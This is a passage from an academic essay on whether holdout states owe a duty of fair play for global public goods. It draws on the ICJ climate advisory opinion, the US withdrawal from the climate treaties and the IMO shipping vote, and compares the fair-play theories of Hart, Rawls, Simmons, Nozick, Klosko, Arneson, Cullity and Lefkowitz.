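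The opinion offers only limited support for binding free riders. A country that emitted almost nothing would bear little responsibility under the duty of prevention, however much it gained from other countries' cuts. The duty to co-operate is closer to fair play, because it applies to all states and the court described it in terms of shared interests and an equitable distribution of burdens. But the court derived this duty from good faith and the interdependence of states, and did not ask whether a state had accepted a benefit.

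The opinion is only advisory, but a government that rejects it still has to argue that the court misread customary international law. Another state could get a binding judgment on that argument only from a court with jurisdiction over the holdout. The United States, for example, ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the mid-1980s. If a claimant did find a court with jurisdiction, the opinion would make its case easier, since according to Foster (2025) it sketches a way to prove that a state's breach caused particular harm.

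### The American argument and the American withdrawal

The United States (2024) had argued otherwise in its March 2024 written statement to the court. It said that states' climate obligations lie primarily in the UN climate treaties, above all the Paris Agreement, because these are the clearest, most specific and most current expression of what states have consented to. It maintained that other sources of law added nothing.

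The statement argued that greenhouse gas emissions differ from the activities to which courts had previously applied the duty of due diligence. It also argued that, if a customary duty did apply, the climate treaties would define what it required of their parties. Any obligations from other sources, it added, would be very general at most, and states would satisfy them by carrying out the treaties they had negotiated and joined.

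This argument has some merit. Governments had spent three decades bargaining over the climate treaties, and other participants in the case also described the results as careful compromises. If a court can find further duties elsewhere, a state that made concessions to get a precise and limited text may feel cheated. It may also be warier of the next negotiation, as Helfer would predict. But the court noted a general principle that rules bearing on the same issue should, where possible, form a single compatible set. The treaties can then make the older duties more precise without abolishing them. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the court rejected some high emitters' argument that the climate treaties took precedence.

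By the time the court gave its opinion, a change in the American position had undermined the earlier argument. The government had given notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and it left a year later. In January 2026 the White House announced that the country would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement is built. Under article 25 of the convention, a withdrawal takes effect no sooner than one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027.

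The 2024 statement cited the treaties as a reason not to look for duties elsewhere. A state that has left them can hardly still argue that it satisfies any customary duty by complying with them. If the court is right about custom, withdrawal ends the United States' specific commitments but not its general duties, and exposes it to the burden of proof described above. Withdrawal ends nearly all of its climate obligations if the American argument is right. Much then depends on whether a state should be able to end its main climate duties with a year's notice. The court's answer is plainly more useful for dealing with holdouts, but that alone doesn't make it a correct account of custom.

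The United States' statement is weak evidence that it is a persistent objector. The commission that drafted the conditions for that status requires a clear objection to the rule, but the United States mainly argued that the duty did not cover emissions, or that complying with treaties would satisfy it if it did. An objection made only now might be too late. The United States could reply that the rule, as applied to the climate, was still forming in 2024, and that disputing a rule's existence is a way of objecting to it. That argument has some chance, but the United States would have to prove its claim.

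The statement also complicates any accusation of free riding. In 2024 the American government told the court that all states needed to act to avoid the worst effects of climate change, and described its own target to cut net emissions to 50 to 52 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a con job. Someone who judges the country by its 2024 position will see a state that values a stable climate but has stopped contributing to it, whereas its new government would present itself as a sincere dissenter. An election can evidently change a country's official view of its interest in the climate without changing the interest itself.

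### The shipping vote

A state can do more than stay outside an agreement. After years of negotiation, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved draft limits on ships' greenhouse gas emissions in April 2025, by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The plan would have set progressively stricter limits on emissions per unit of energy used by ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, and charged owners whose ships exceeded them.

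The framework took the form of amendments to the main treaty on pollution from ships, which handles reluctant states better than most treaties do. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, which then comes into force unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, object. A party that objects in time is not bound. But the treaty also requires parties to treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than their own, and an objecting state counts as a non-party for that amendment. A holdout's ships would therefore have been subject to the new rules in most of the world's large ports.

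This probably helps explain why the American government tried to stop the amendments when it could have opted out. In October 2025, a week before the vote on adoption, three cabinet secretaries threatened governments that supported the plan. The possible measures included extra port fees, a ban on their ships in American ports, visa restrictions for crews and sanctions on officials. On 17 October the members voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn the decision for a year.

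A government could vote for delay without opposing the plan, and the threats were not the only influence on the vote. Oil exporters had opposed the charges from the start, and other governments worried about the cost of imports or about who would receive the money. Still, a small country whose economy depends on its shipping register had good reason to take the threats seriously. Benvenisti and Downs describe a similar situation to this one, in which each delegation was formally free to vote as it chose but one government could heavily penalize the others for some choices. Ginsburg had thought that power in the new era depended more on expertise than on coercion, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in London.

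The episode is also hard to describe as free riding. A free rider would want other states to clean up their ships while its own went on as before. The port rules left little room for that, and the American government tried to keep any state from adopting the plan. The United States acted as a dissenter, or as a state protecting its trade and fuel exports, and it did more damage to the common effort than a free rider would have by staying away.

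Krisch found that powerful states used unilateral pressure to get around the need for weaker states' consent. Here a powerful state used the same kind of pressure to stop a large group from making a rule that would have applied to its own ships. The methods he describes can therefore block a public good as easily as supply one, depending on what the strongest states want.

The supporters still had some power because ships need their ports. Since 2024 the European Union has charged large ships for emissions on voyages to and from its harbours, counting half the emissions when the other port is outside the Union. A ship sailing from Houston to Rotterdam owes the charge whatever flag it flies. The United States has no obligation under the scheme, and its consent was never required. But the EU had to scale back its charges on foreign airlines, and it can keep charging foreign ships only as long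 as it is willing to bear any retaliation.

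## The principle of fair play and its conditions

Fair play is a claim that people who have contributed to a common effort make against someone who enjoys the results without helping. The European Union doesn't need such a claim to charge a foreign ship, because the ship needs European ports whether or not its owner has treated anyone unfairly. Philosophers developed the principle for individuals, mainly to explain why citizens should obey the law, and David Lefkowitz has since extended it to states. Philosophers disagree most about how it applies to people who never asked for the benefit, and many holdout states are in that position.

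### Hart and Rawls

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who have followed the rules when required have a right to the same compliance from anyone who has benefited. He held that beneficiaries owe this compliance to those members, even if the rules let officials enforce it.

In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) compares this with a fuller version that John Rawls published in 1964. Rawls supposed a just scheme that benefits its members, works only if nearly everyone co-operates, and requires some sacrifice from each person who does. He also supposed that someone who does not co-operate can still share in the benefits if the others do. Under these conditions, a person who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do their part.

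Hart wrote of people who have benefited, while Rawls wrote of people who have accepted benefits. Simmons illustrates the difference with a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that happens to make him stronger and more intelligent. The victim has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit.

With Hart's wording, the argument against an outsider goes like this:

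1. Some people are running a co-operative scheme.
2. Its rules cost them something, in money, effort or freedom.
3. An outsider benefits because they keep the rules.
4. The scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly.
5. Anyone who benefits from other people's sacrifices in a fair scheme owes them a share of the burden.
6. So the outsider owes a share.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the particular case, and premise 5 is the moral principle. Rawls would replace "benefits" with "accepts benefits" in premises 3 and 5.

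Even premise 1 is disputed. Simmons thinks a scheme exists only where people know they are working together for a common purpose, and he doubts that most taxpayers see themselves this way. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, agrees that the members' intentions matter, but thinks most taxpayers do mean to co-operate. He adds that a latent intention may be enough, if people would see themselves as co-operating once they understood what they were doing.

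Simmons also objects to Rawls's version of premise 4, which requires the whole scheme to be just. If a housing co-operative gives one tenant less than a fair share of heating, that tenant has a complaint, but a neighbour who gets a full share can't use it as an excuse for paying nothing. Simmons would drop the condition and make each person's burden proportionate to the benefits the scheme allots them. He thinks even members of a criminal conspiracy can owe each other fair play, although stronger moral reasons will usually override the obligation.

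### What fair play adds to promises, gratitude and harm

Fair play can bind people who made no promise, and even people who refused to make one. Simmons imagines a neighbourhood where the piped water has gone bad and a majority votes to dig a public well. A resident called Jones declares that nothing could make him support the plan, so his neighbours dig and maintain the well without him. Jones later starts taking some water home every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Simmons argues that Jones now owes the others a share of the work, even though he plainly hasn't consented to the scheme.

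Gratitude doesn't need a promise either, but it leaves unclear what a person owes, and it usually depends on the benefactor's having meant to help. If villagers drain a marsh to get rid of mosquitoes, thinking only of their own children, a newcomer who is spared malaria has little reason to be grateful to them. They could still complain if she left her stretch of the ditches for them to clear, and they would be asking her for something specific, which is to clear it herself.

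A free rider may harm nobody, because a single non-contributor makes almost no difference once a large group has produced a public good. The duty not to harm others therefore doesn't explain the complaint against free riders well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the usual explanation of why free riding can still be wrong. The free rider claims a privilege while relying on everyone else not to claim it, which is unfair even if nobody is worse off.

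Arneson gives harm a larger role. He points out that when some people do not contribute, the others have to contribute more. So if someone's compliance would help nobody, enjoying the benefit without complying may not be wrong. Simmons disagrees. His example is a town that bans evening lawn watering to maintain water pressure, although half of the households could water without affecting the pressure. He thinks a resident who waters anyway still treats the others unfairly.

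Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, offers a way to settle many such cases. If an army needs only half of the eligible adults, being excused from service is a benefit. People may not simply grant it to themselves, but a lottery could distribute it fairly. The same reasoning supports Simmons's view of the lawns, since the town could have let households take turns. Arneson's view seems right for a restriction that would do no good even if everyone obeyed it.

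### Nozick's public address system

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known counterexample to the principle. Some residents find a public address system and post a rota that gives each of the neighbourhood's 365 adults one day to play records, read out news and tell funny stories. One man has sometimes opened his window to listen and has laughed at a few of the stories. When his turn comes after 138 days, he would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day for them. Nozick thinks the man surely does not have to take his turn.

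Nozick's example is an objection to premise 5. He does not use it to dispute premises 1 and 2, and he accepts premise 3, since the man did enjoy himself. A defender can limit premise 5 to benefits that are worth more to a person than their share of the burden, which Nozick himself suggests as a minimum. The case as he describes it is then no longer a counterexample, but he thinks the narrower premise is also false.

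One of his reasons is that other residents may enjoy the broadcasts far more than this man does, so an equal turn would be unfair to him. Another is that the man may prefer a different scheme that the broadcasts have crowded out. Both objections have reasonable replies. Simmons suggests that shares could be proportionate, perhaps an hour for someone who hardly listens and a day and a half for an enthusiast. Arneson replies that a scheme that prevents a much better one is harmful on balance, and so creates no duty.

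These replies do not answer Nozick's main objection, which is that people cannot create a debt by giving others something they did not ask for and then demanding payment. A gang that threw books into people's houses could not charge for them, however good the books were. He concludes that the rules of a scheme bind only those who have consented to them.

### Simmons's acceptance condition

Simmons replies that Nozick has refuted only the version of the principle that covers everyone who benefits. Simmons calls that version outrageous too, but thinks Rawls avoids it by requiring people to accept the benefits. Jones owes a share because he went and took the water, while the man with the open window had a scheme built up around him.

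A person accepts a benefit, in Simmons's sense, by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. The first is easy to recognise where a benefit is what he calls readily available, meaning that people can easily avoid it. Someone who asks the police to watch her house while she is away has accepted that protection. Ordinary police patrols are what he calls an open benefit, because she could avoid the safety they provide only by moving away. She can't try to get it, since she gets it anyway, so she can accept it only by taking it willingly and knowingly. For this, all of the following must be true:

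- She does not regard the benefit as forced on her against her will.
- She thinks it is worth the price, so that she would choose the benefit with its burden over having neither.
- She understands that it comes from a co-operative scheme. She does not think of it as free for the taking, or as something she has bought from a central authority.

A person can accept a benefit without realising that this creates a duty, and her belief about the benefit's worth doesn't have to be correct. Simmons allows that citizens who think the burdens of government outweigh its benefits may be mistaken, but says that while they believe this, they have not accepted those benefits.

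Few people pass this test for the benefits of government. Many barely notice these benefits, some think they cost too much, and others regard their taxes as payment for services. Simmons concludes that fair play can at best explain the political obligations of a very few citizens in a very few states.

Simmons admits that his condition conflicts with ordinary feelings about free riders. In another of his examples, the residents of a neighbourhood share the gardening on common land, and two tenants refuse to help. Oscar likes weeds and hates what the others are doing. Willie enjoys the tidy gardens as much as anybody, but would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than give up his weekends to help. People would call Willie a free rider, but Simmons compares him to Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all day and enjoys its gardens just as much. Simmons thinks it would be ridiculous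 to demand that Sam weed the flower beds, and he sees no important difference between Sam and Willie.

This comparison supports the acceptance condition less than it seems to. Willie thinks the gardening is a greater burden to him than the gardens are worth. If he is right, he has no obligation even under Nozick's minimum condition, whether or not he has accepted the benefits. The acceptance condition makes a difference when someone refuses because of a mistake. If Willie's flat would flood every winter unless the residents cleared the drains, and he sincerely but wrongly believed that it would not, Simmons would still have to excuse him.

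### Klosko's indispensable goods

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, noticed that Nozick's examples concern things of little value. It seems wrong to restrict people's freedom in order to give them something they could easily do without. But Klosko thinks opinions change when people need the good.

Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they intend to massacre its people. The territory introduces compulsory military service, with long obligations in the reserves. One man would rather not serve, and enough others do to keep him safe. He has not accepted the benefit in Simmons's sense, because the defence scheme was set up around him without any choice on his part. Klosko still finds it obvious that the man is a free rider and ought to serve. He reaches the same conclusion about a driver who ignores limits on dangerous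 air pollution, and a resident who ignores water rationing when a drought threatens the harvest everyone depends on.

Klosko proposes three conditions under which people owe a share of the cost of a good that nobody can exclude them from:

- The good is worth what it costs to provide.
- It is presumptively beneficial, meaning that everyone in the community can be presumed to need it for an acceptable life. Physical security is the clearest example.
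- The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

He accepts that people normally have a right to decide whether to join a scheme, but he thinks the right gives way when the good is indispensable. The scheme's members have the burden of proving that it meets the conditions, because the person who refuses did not ask to join.

Klosko assesses the first condition for the community as a whole, and so for its typical member, for whom the benefits must obviously outweigh the burdens. A soldier whom the army chose fairly for a dangerous mission can therefore have a duty to go, even if he personally will lose by it. But the benefits of defending a city don't outweigh the burdens when defeat is almost certain. When Athens threatened Melos with overwhelming force, the Melians valued their freedom above everything, but Klosko doubts that they could oblige a dissenting citizen to join a hopeless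 resistance. However important a good is, the scheme must also have a reasonable chance of providing it.

Klosko extends the duty to less important goods, such as roads and parks, when the same scheme also provides indispensable ones. The burden of proof then shifts to the objector, who must show that the whole package has become unfair or is no longer worth contributing to. This extension is the least convincing part of his account, because it is not clear why neighbours who can't make a man contribute to broadcasts can do so once they have also organised a fire brigade.

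Some philosophers accept that people owe something for public goods but argue that they may choose how to repay it. In one example, a runner refuses to help clear the local paths but bakes cakes every week for those who do. Klosko has no objection if the path-clearers are content. He even thinks it unfair for neighbours who have trimmed the trees to order a woman to paint the fire station when she had no say in the decision. He is much stricter about indispensable goods. He imagines a conscript who offers to make documentaries about the army instead of serving. If everyone could choose a substitute like this, the country might have no soldiers. People also tend to overrate their own efforts. The members of the scheme have biases too, so Klosko would settle disagreements by democratic procedures in which everyone has a vote.

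He also argues that fair play does not apply to weakest-link goods, which is a severe limit on the principle. If defending a country required every citizen to serve, one refusal would leave it undefended, so the refuser would have no benefit to enjoy unfairly. The people the refuser endangered would have to rely on the duty not to harm others.

### Arneson and Cullity on what makes free riding unfair

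Arneson concedes much of Nozick's point about unsolicited benefits. If people could have asked for payment before providing a benefit but didn't, the benefit is a gift. But a group producing a public good usually can't bargain with each beneficiary, because anyone who refuses will get the good anyway. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, villagers can't build a fence against tigers without protecting everybody in the village, whereas Nozick's gang could easily have offered its books for sale. Arneson therefore limits the principle to goods from which nobody can be excluded.

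Arneson's 1982 version of the principle also requires that the good be worth its cost to each recipient and that the scheme divide its burdens fairly. It must be impractical to attract enough contributors by offering them private rewards. Finally, the recipients must either have accepted the good voluntarily or have been unable to do so. Simmons excuses people who had no choice about receiving a benefit, but Arneson doesn't require acceptance from them because they could not have given it.

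Arneson also separates doing wrong from deserving blame. A person who takes someone else's car without permission acts wrongly even if he has no bad motive. Similarly, a person with strange views may benefit greatly from national defence but sincerely deny that it benefits her. She is a free rider if she refuses to pay, though she may deserve no blame unless her ignorance is her own fault.

Critics reply that taking advantage of people requires taking something. Arneson answers with the example of a robbery in which the cash register springs open and money lands in a bystander's lap. The bystander did not seek the money but would do wrong by keeping it. The comparison is imperfect because the bystander can return the money, while nobody can return a year of safety. The example still shows that a person can treat others unfairly by what she does after receiving a benefit.

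In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) tries to explain why free riding is unfair. He starts with a passenger who travels without paying on a transport system that relies on passengers' honesty. She harms nobody, but she gives herself preferential treatment, since the service exists only because other passengers are willing to pay. He then asks whether it matters that she deliberately took the ride.

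The passenger seems to act unfairly because she refuses to pay for something that only other people's payments make possible. Her intention to take the benefit doesn't explain the unfairness, since honest passengers intend that too. Nor does an intention to take it without paying, because she might have boarded meaning to pay and changed her mind when no conductor appeared, which seems just as unfair. Someone who never chose the benefit can refuse in the same way. Cullity gives the example of a fisherman whose colleagues all stop polluting their lake and pay to clean it up. He carries on as before, telling them to find another lake if they don't want to benefit him. Cullity thinks he is as unfair as the passenger.

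This argument does not fully answer defenders of the acceptance requirement, who can reply that the passenger could have walked, while the fisherman could avoid the duty only by giving up his lake. Requiring acceptance lets people control which burdens they take on, and that control may matter whatever their intentions are.

Cullity protects people from unreasonable demands in another way. On his version, it is unfair to refuse a scheme's demands if all three of these conditions are met:

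- Other people's participation gives the person a net benefit, even after she has paid her own share.
- Practically everyone would not be worse off if people had to meet all the demands that fairness would require them to treat in the same way.
- Her refusal is not itself a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The second condition rules out demands like that of elves who repair a householder's shoes overnight and leave a bill. Even if the work is worth the money, if he had to pay, then in fairness everyone would have to pay for any unsolicited service worth its price, and ordinary commerce would become hopelessly inefficient. The fishermen's demand meets the condition because nearly everyone gains from a general practice of making fair sacrifices to protect a shared livelihood.

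Arneson and Cullity disagree about enforcement. Arneson thinks every moral duty is in principle suitable for enforcement, as long as the penalties are proportionate. Cullity thinks the fisherman acts unfairly but that his colleagues may not force him to pay. If everyone could enforce their own complaints of unfairness, people would be worse off than if they left enforcement to the police. He allows coercion only where the scheme's methods of coercion also meet his three conditions.

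### Three cases

The differences are easiest to see when each version is applied to the same three cases. In the first, Nozick's broadcasters ask the man for only an hour of his time, and he enjoys the broadcasts slightly more than he would enjoy having that hour free. In the second, a pacifist refuses to support the defence of a country that faces a real threat, because she thinks all killing is wrong and would prefer the country to have no army. In the third, neighbours take turns pumping water from their well, but Jones refuses to pump and fills his bucket at night.

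| Version | Broadcasts for an hour's work | Defence, refused by a pacifist | Water from the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's wording | Owes a share | Owes a share if she benefits | Owes a share |
| Simmons | Owes a share only if he accepts the benefit | No duty | Owes a share |
| Klosko | No duty | Presumed duty, which other moral reasons may outweigh | Owes a share |
| Arneson | Owes a share if the others could not have bargained with him first | Owes a share if defence is worth its cost to her | Owes a share, by an indirect route |
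| Cullity | Probably no duty | Owes a share unless her objection is legitimate | Owes a share |

Klosko's version most easily supports the view that the man owes nothing for the broadcasts, since nobody needs them for an acceptable life. On Simmons's version, he owes the hour if he likes the bargain and doesn't feel that his neighbours have forced it on him, but not if he resents the arrangement. Cullity could argue that if the man owed time to every group that slightly entertained him, he would soon have little time for himself.

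They disagree more sharply about the pacifist. She would refuse both defence and its burdens, so on Simmons's version she has not accepted defence, and the others have no fair-play complaint against her. Klosko says that a conscientious objector can still have an obligation to serve, though her objection may justify her in not fulfilling it. For Cullity, it matters whether pacifism is a legitimate objection to armed defence, and her sincerity does not settle that. Arneson's discussion applies to a slightly different person, who refuses to contribute and denies that defence makes her safer. He would call her a free rider if she is wrong.

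Defenders of the principle can explain without much difficulty why Jones, who takes water from the well, owes a share of the work. Klosko treats a well as an excludable good, because its owners can keep people away, and says that anyone who chooses to draw water takes on a share of the work. Arneson's version covers only goods from which nobody can be excluded. But he says that in an honour system on the underground, passengers who pay also produce a second good, the low fares that are possible without inspectors. Nobody who rides can be excluded from that good. He could say the same about a well that needs no guard. Nozick could not appeal to fair play, though he could still accuse Jones of stealing.

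### Sincere refusal

Versions of the principle differ in how valuable the good must be. Let c be the cost of a person's share, v the value she sincerely puts on the good, and w its real value to her. Leaving the other conditions aside, Hart's wording requires only that w is greater than zero. Arneson and Cullity require w to be greater than c. Simmons requires v to be greater than c. Klosko requires w to be clearly greater than c for the typical member of the community, and the good to be indispensable.

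A person who sincerely refuses because she thinks the good is not worth what she would have to contribute has a v below c. On Simmons's version, that is enough to defeat the duty, whatever w is. This version also excuses some people who would regret the scheme's collapse. Willie would miss the gardens, so his v is above zero, but he would rather lose them than help. Regret at losing a benefit is therefore weaker evidence of free riding than willingness to contribute to it.

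On Klosko's version, someone who sincerely refuses may still have the duty, because he asks what members of the community regard, or should regard, as necessary for an acceptable life. But a person with unusual beliefs or circumstances is free of the obligation if the others cannot show that the good benefits her enough. Klosko expects such cases to be rare and peculiar.

Both approaches leave room for self-interested judgment. If people are excused from contributing because they sincerely place a low value on the good, they have a reason to talk themselves into that view, and Klosko cites psychological research showing that people judge moral questions in ways that favour their own interests. If they are not excused, the members of a scheme can tell an outsider what is good for her, and they have an interest in her contributing. Klosko's placing of the burden of proof on the members reduces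 the second danger but does not remove it, since somebody still has to decide whether they have proved their case.

When nobody could reasonably doubt the value of a good, the two versions seldom give different results in practice. Few people threatened with massacre sincerely think that defence is worthless. The results differ most when people dispute the danger itself. Suppose a holdout sincerely believes that the others are restraining themselves to prevent a disaster that would never have happened. On Klosko's version, the others would have to show that the danger is real and that their restraint reduces it enough to justify the burden. On Simmons's version, even if they proved this, the holdout would owe them nothing under fair play until it believed them.

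## Whether a state can owe a duty of fair play

Simmons's version of fair play depends on what a person believes about a benefit and the burdens that come with it. A state has no mind, and its ministers, parliament and people may all disagree about whether a treaty is worth having. Anyone who applies the acceptance condition to states has to explain whose beliefs count and why the rest of the country should bear the resulting burdens. Lefkowitz has tried to explain both. In *The Principle of Fairness and States' Duty to Obey International Law* (2011), he argued that many existing states have a moral duty to obey international law simply because it is law, but that a state has this duty only if it accepts the benefits that international law provides.

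### Lefkowitz's argument

Lefkowitz asks whether international law itself gives states a moral reason to comply, as it would have to for a reporting deadline or a notice period. He therefore sets aside cases such as genocide, which states ought not to commit whatever the law says. He also rejects the argument that states are committed to obeying international law because they make it by consensus, since how a legal duty arises is a separate question from whether a state is morally obliged to carry it out.

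Lefkowitz has to show that states, like persons, are protected from having benefits imposed on them. Nozick's objection to unsolicited benefits was about individuals, and Lefkowitz does not assume that states are moral persons because the law treats them as legal ones, so he argues from self-determination. The members of a political community have a claim to pursue their way of life together without interference. He bases this claim on respect for each member as an autonomous agent. If foreigners could obligate the community by sending it benefits, they would be deciding how it used its money and effort. For example, one country could build a lighthouse and order its neighbour across the strait to pay half the cost for ever. The claim has limits, because every community has some duties to outsiders that do not depend on its choices. Within those limits, a state owes fair play only for benefits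 that it has accepted.

States act through officials, so they must accept benefits through officials too. Lefkowitz sets two conditions. The officials must accept the benefits knowingly and willingly, understanding that the benefits come from other states' obedience and thinking them worth their own state's obedience. They must also have the moral standing to bind their people.

The officials' belief doesn't have to be true. Lefkowitz argues that it also doesn't matter what they compare their state's position with, even though a state could be better off than in a world without law but worse off than under some fairer set of rules. Acceptance requires only that officials believe their state gains on balance. They may resent particular rules, such as those against trading in certain narcotics, and still believe that the body of law as a whole is worth the burdens it imposes.

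Simmons doubted that many citizens accept the benefits of government, because they barely notice them or think they have bought them from the state. These doubts apply less to foreign ministries, which employ lawyers to track other states' obligations and diplomats to complain about breaches. They also have no world government to buy the benefits from. A country's embassies, for example, are safe mostly because host states choose to respect them. Lefkowitz suggests that this lack of a central authority, which people often lament, may be a moral advantage.

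States also have more ways to opt out than citizens do, since they can decline treaties and object to new customs. Lefkowitz concedes that peremptory norms are an exception and that some states lack the resources to follow every legal development or keep objecting. Commentators on his paper complained that international affairs involve as much coercion as co-operation. He replies that coercion that enforces the law can support the duty, because it assures those who obey that others will not take advantage of them.

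The argument doesn't establish that holdouts have a duty to comply with a treaty. Lefkowitz's co-operative scheme is the international legal order as a whole, and one of its rules is that a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't joined. If nine states conclude a treaty to close their virus laboratories, the tenth can stay out and still obey international law. Extending the argument to that state would require treating the laboratory treaty itself as the scheme and showing that the state accepts the treaty's benefits.

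Lefkowitz allows that a state that tries to get excludable benefits may have a moral obligation, but not a legal one, to keep to the treaty's terms, whether or not it thinks the benefits are worth the restrictions. If the nine members share disease-surveillance data with anyone who asks, and the tenth state asks for it, that state has gone some way towards accepting the scheme. The lower risk of a pandemic is a harder case because the tenth state receives it without asking.

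Lefkowitz has since given the duty a different basis. *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2023) argues that states have a moral duty to obey international law if and only if they will realise justice better by following it than by following their own judgment. On this view, acceptance is unnecessary. A government that badly misjudges the danger of engineered viruses might have to defer to rules that get it right. But those rules would still have to be law for that government, so the new basis doesn't bind states to agreements they haven't joined either.

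### Keohane's duty and Posner's denial

The political scientist Robert Keohane had already defended a duty that does not require acceptance. In *Closing the Fairness-Practice Gap* (1989), he takes the fairness principle from Hart and Rawls but justifies it by its consequences. He concludes that all governments are morally obliged to support international institutions that supply global public goods.

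Keohane asks each government only for a proportionate contribution. A stricter utilitarian rule would make a government contribute whenever the others would gain more than it lost. In the earlier pollution example, each of ten states can make a cut that costs it 3 and gives every state a benefit of 1. The stricter rule would require a state to make the cut even if nobody else did, because the other nine would gain 9 in total. Keohane thinks such a rule is philosophically questionable as well as politically unrealistic. He also applies his own principle, to a lesser extent, to goods that are only partly public. For instance, a country outside a trade agreement may still get some of the lower tariffs through most-favoured-nation rules, which extend to it the terms given to others.

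Keohane's version covers the sincere dissenters whom Lefkowitz excuses, but it gives the members of an agreement a weaker complaint. Hart gave them a right to the beneficiary's compliance, while Keohane says one can establish obligations to international society in general without showing that any particular state has a right to another's action. Small countries are also a problem for an argument from consequences, because if a country's refusal makes no measurable difference, the case for contributing must rest on the good effects of a general rule that governments should contribute.

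The legal scholar Eric Posner denied that states have a duty of fair play. In *Do States Have a Moral Obligation to Obey International Law?* (2003), he argued that they have no moral obligation to obey international law. He also doubted that individuals' reasons for keeping promises carry over to states, since only individuals can bear the burden of a state's obligations and most of them made no promise.

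### From governments to citizens

Suppose the tenth state's elected government accepts the benefits of the laboratory treaty and therefore has a duty to the other nine states to close its own laboratory. Four hundred scientists would lose their jobs, and taxpayers would have to support them. Few of these people have accepted the treaty's benefits in Simmons's sense, and most may never have heard of it. Fair play between states explains why the other nine have a claim against the tenth, but not why these people should have to satisfy it.

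Lefkowitz needs a separate account of why citizens must comply with their representatives' decisions, and he has defended one based on democratic authority. If Simmons is right that fair play gives very few citizens political obligations, and no other principle does better, a state could owe something it has no right to make its citizens provide.

This difficulty affects treaties just as much. When a government signs a treaty, the burdens fall on people who did not sign, including some who are not yet born. Posner can accept that the difficulty extends to treaties, since he denies that states are morally obliged to obey them at all. Defenders of the consent rule can't easily accept this, because they think a government's signature can commit its people. They then have to explain why its acceptance of a benefit never could.

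Ratification and acceptance of a benefit still differ in degree. Ratification usually follows a public procedure, often with a vote in parliament, so citizens have some chance to object. Officials could come to accept a benefit in Lefkowitz's sense without announcing it or even making a formal decision. It seems reasonable to require more than a minister's private belief before imposing a burden on citizens.

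### From unrepresentative regimes to their peoples

Lefkowitz does not think a dictator's officials can accept the benefits of other states' restraint on behalf of their people, even if they know exactly what those benefits are. Likewise, he thinks a community has no fair-play obligation to repay what an illegitimate regime borrowed in its name, although it may have other moral or prudential reasons to repay.

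This leaves some of the most worrying holdouts outside the argument. In *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law*, Follesdal agrees with the philosopher Thomas Christiano that a non-democratic government's claim to act for its citizens looks false when they cannot hold it to account. But he sees good reasons to hold such governments to treaties where this is crucial for goals such as fighting climate change or piracy. Other states need to predict what these governments will do, and the governments' own citizens may also benefit from the treaty. However, he thinks it may be right to deny non-democratic governments the power to make their successors repay loans.

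The contrast between treaties and loans matters for public goods that depend on restraint. A dictator who borrows money can spend it on palaces and leave the people with the debt. If the same dictator has to close a virus laboratory, the people lose whatever income it brought in but are less likely to die in a pandemic. The objection to burdening people without their authority is therefore much stronger against a demand for money than against a demand to stop something dangerous. But this doesn't supply the acceptance that fair play requires, so the dictator's reason to stop has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the danger to everyone else.

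### From contributing to obeying

Even a state that owes a contribution might not have to obey rules that other states wrote. Armstrong (2016), in *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection*, applies fair play across borders but treats these two duties separately. In one example, two countries depend on fish from a shared lake. A vent on one country's side starts releasing methane, which will kill all the fish unless that country pays for a concrete cap. Armstrong thinks it would be unjust for the other country to refuse to share the cost, although no common institution links the two. Showing that the country with the vent could also set its neighbour's fishing quotas would take a further argument.

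Some philosophers think that fair play never requires people to submit to the rules of a scheme, and that only consent can. Tosi (2016), in *Playing Fair and Following the Rules*, argues that fair play can require it. The answer probably depends on the good. A country can help to limit climate change by building wind farms, protecting forests or paying for cuts elsewhere, and Armstrong says that those who offset their emissions have already done their share. But if the tenth state's government offers to pay for vaccines and keeps its laboratory open, the laboratory still has a 2 per cent chance each year of starting a pandemic, and only closing it or making it safe removes that danger.

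That still falls short of a duty to accept the whole treaty. The nine members may have agreed to report accidents within 48 hours through a particular office, when 72 hours and another office would have worked equally well. Follesdal quotes a principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that bears on such details. When people need some rule and a community has generally adopted one of several acceptable ones, it is wrong to break that rule merely for convenience. Scanlon adds that the adoption doesn't have to be unanimous, because such practices would otherwise be very hard to establish.

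This argument supports obeying particular rules better than fair play alone does, but it covers only rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Follesdal warns that customs may survive because dominant states like them, and Lefkowitz holds that a state has no fair-play duty to carry out the unjust terms of a clearly unjust treaty, even if it has ratified the treaty.

### Praise without payment

In 2010 Ecuador offered to leave close to 900 million barrels of oil under the rainforest of the Yasuní National Park if the rest of the world contributed $3.6 billion by 2023, or about $4 a barrel. When Ecuador's government abandoned the plan in August 2013, it had received only $13 million in deposits, less than 0.4 per cent of the target.

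Foreign leaders regularly urge rainforest countries to stop deforestation. Armstrong suggests these appeals could be evidence that outsiders have asked for the benefit and are still negotiating the price. He doesn't rely on this argument, because leaders may not express the wishes of everyone they represent.

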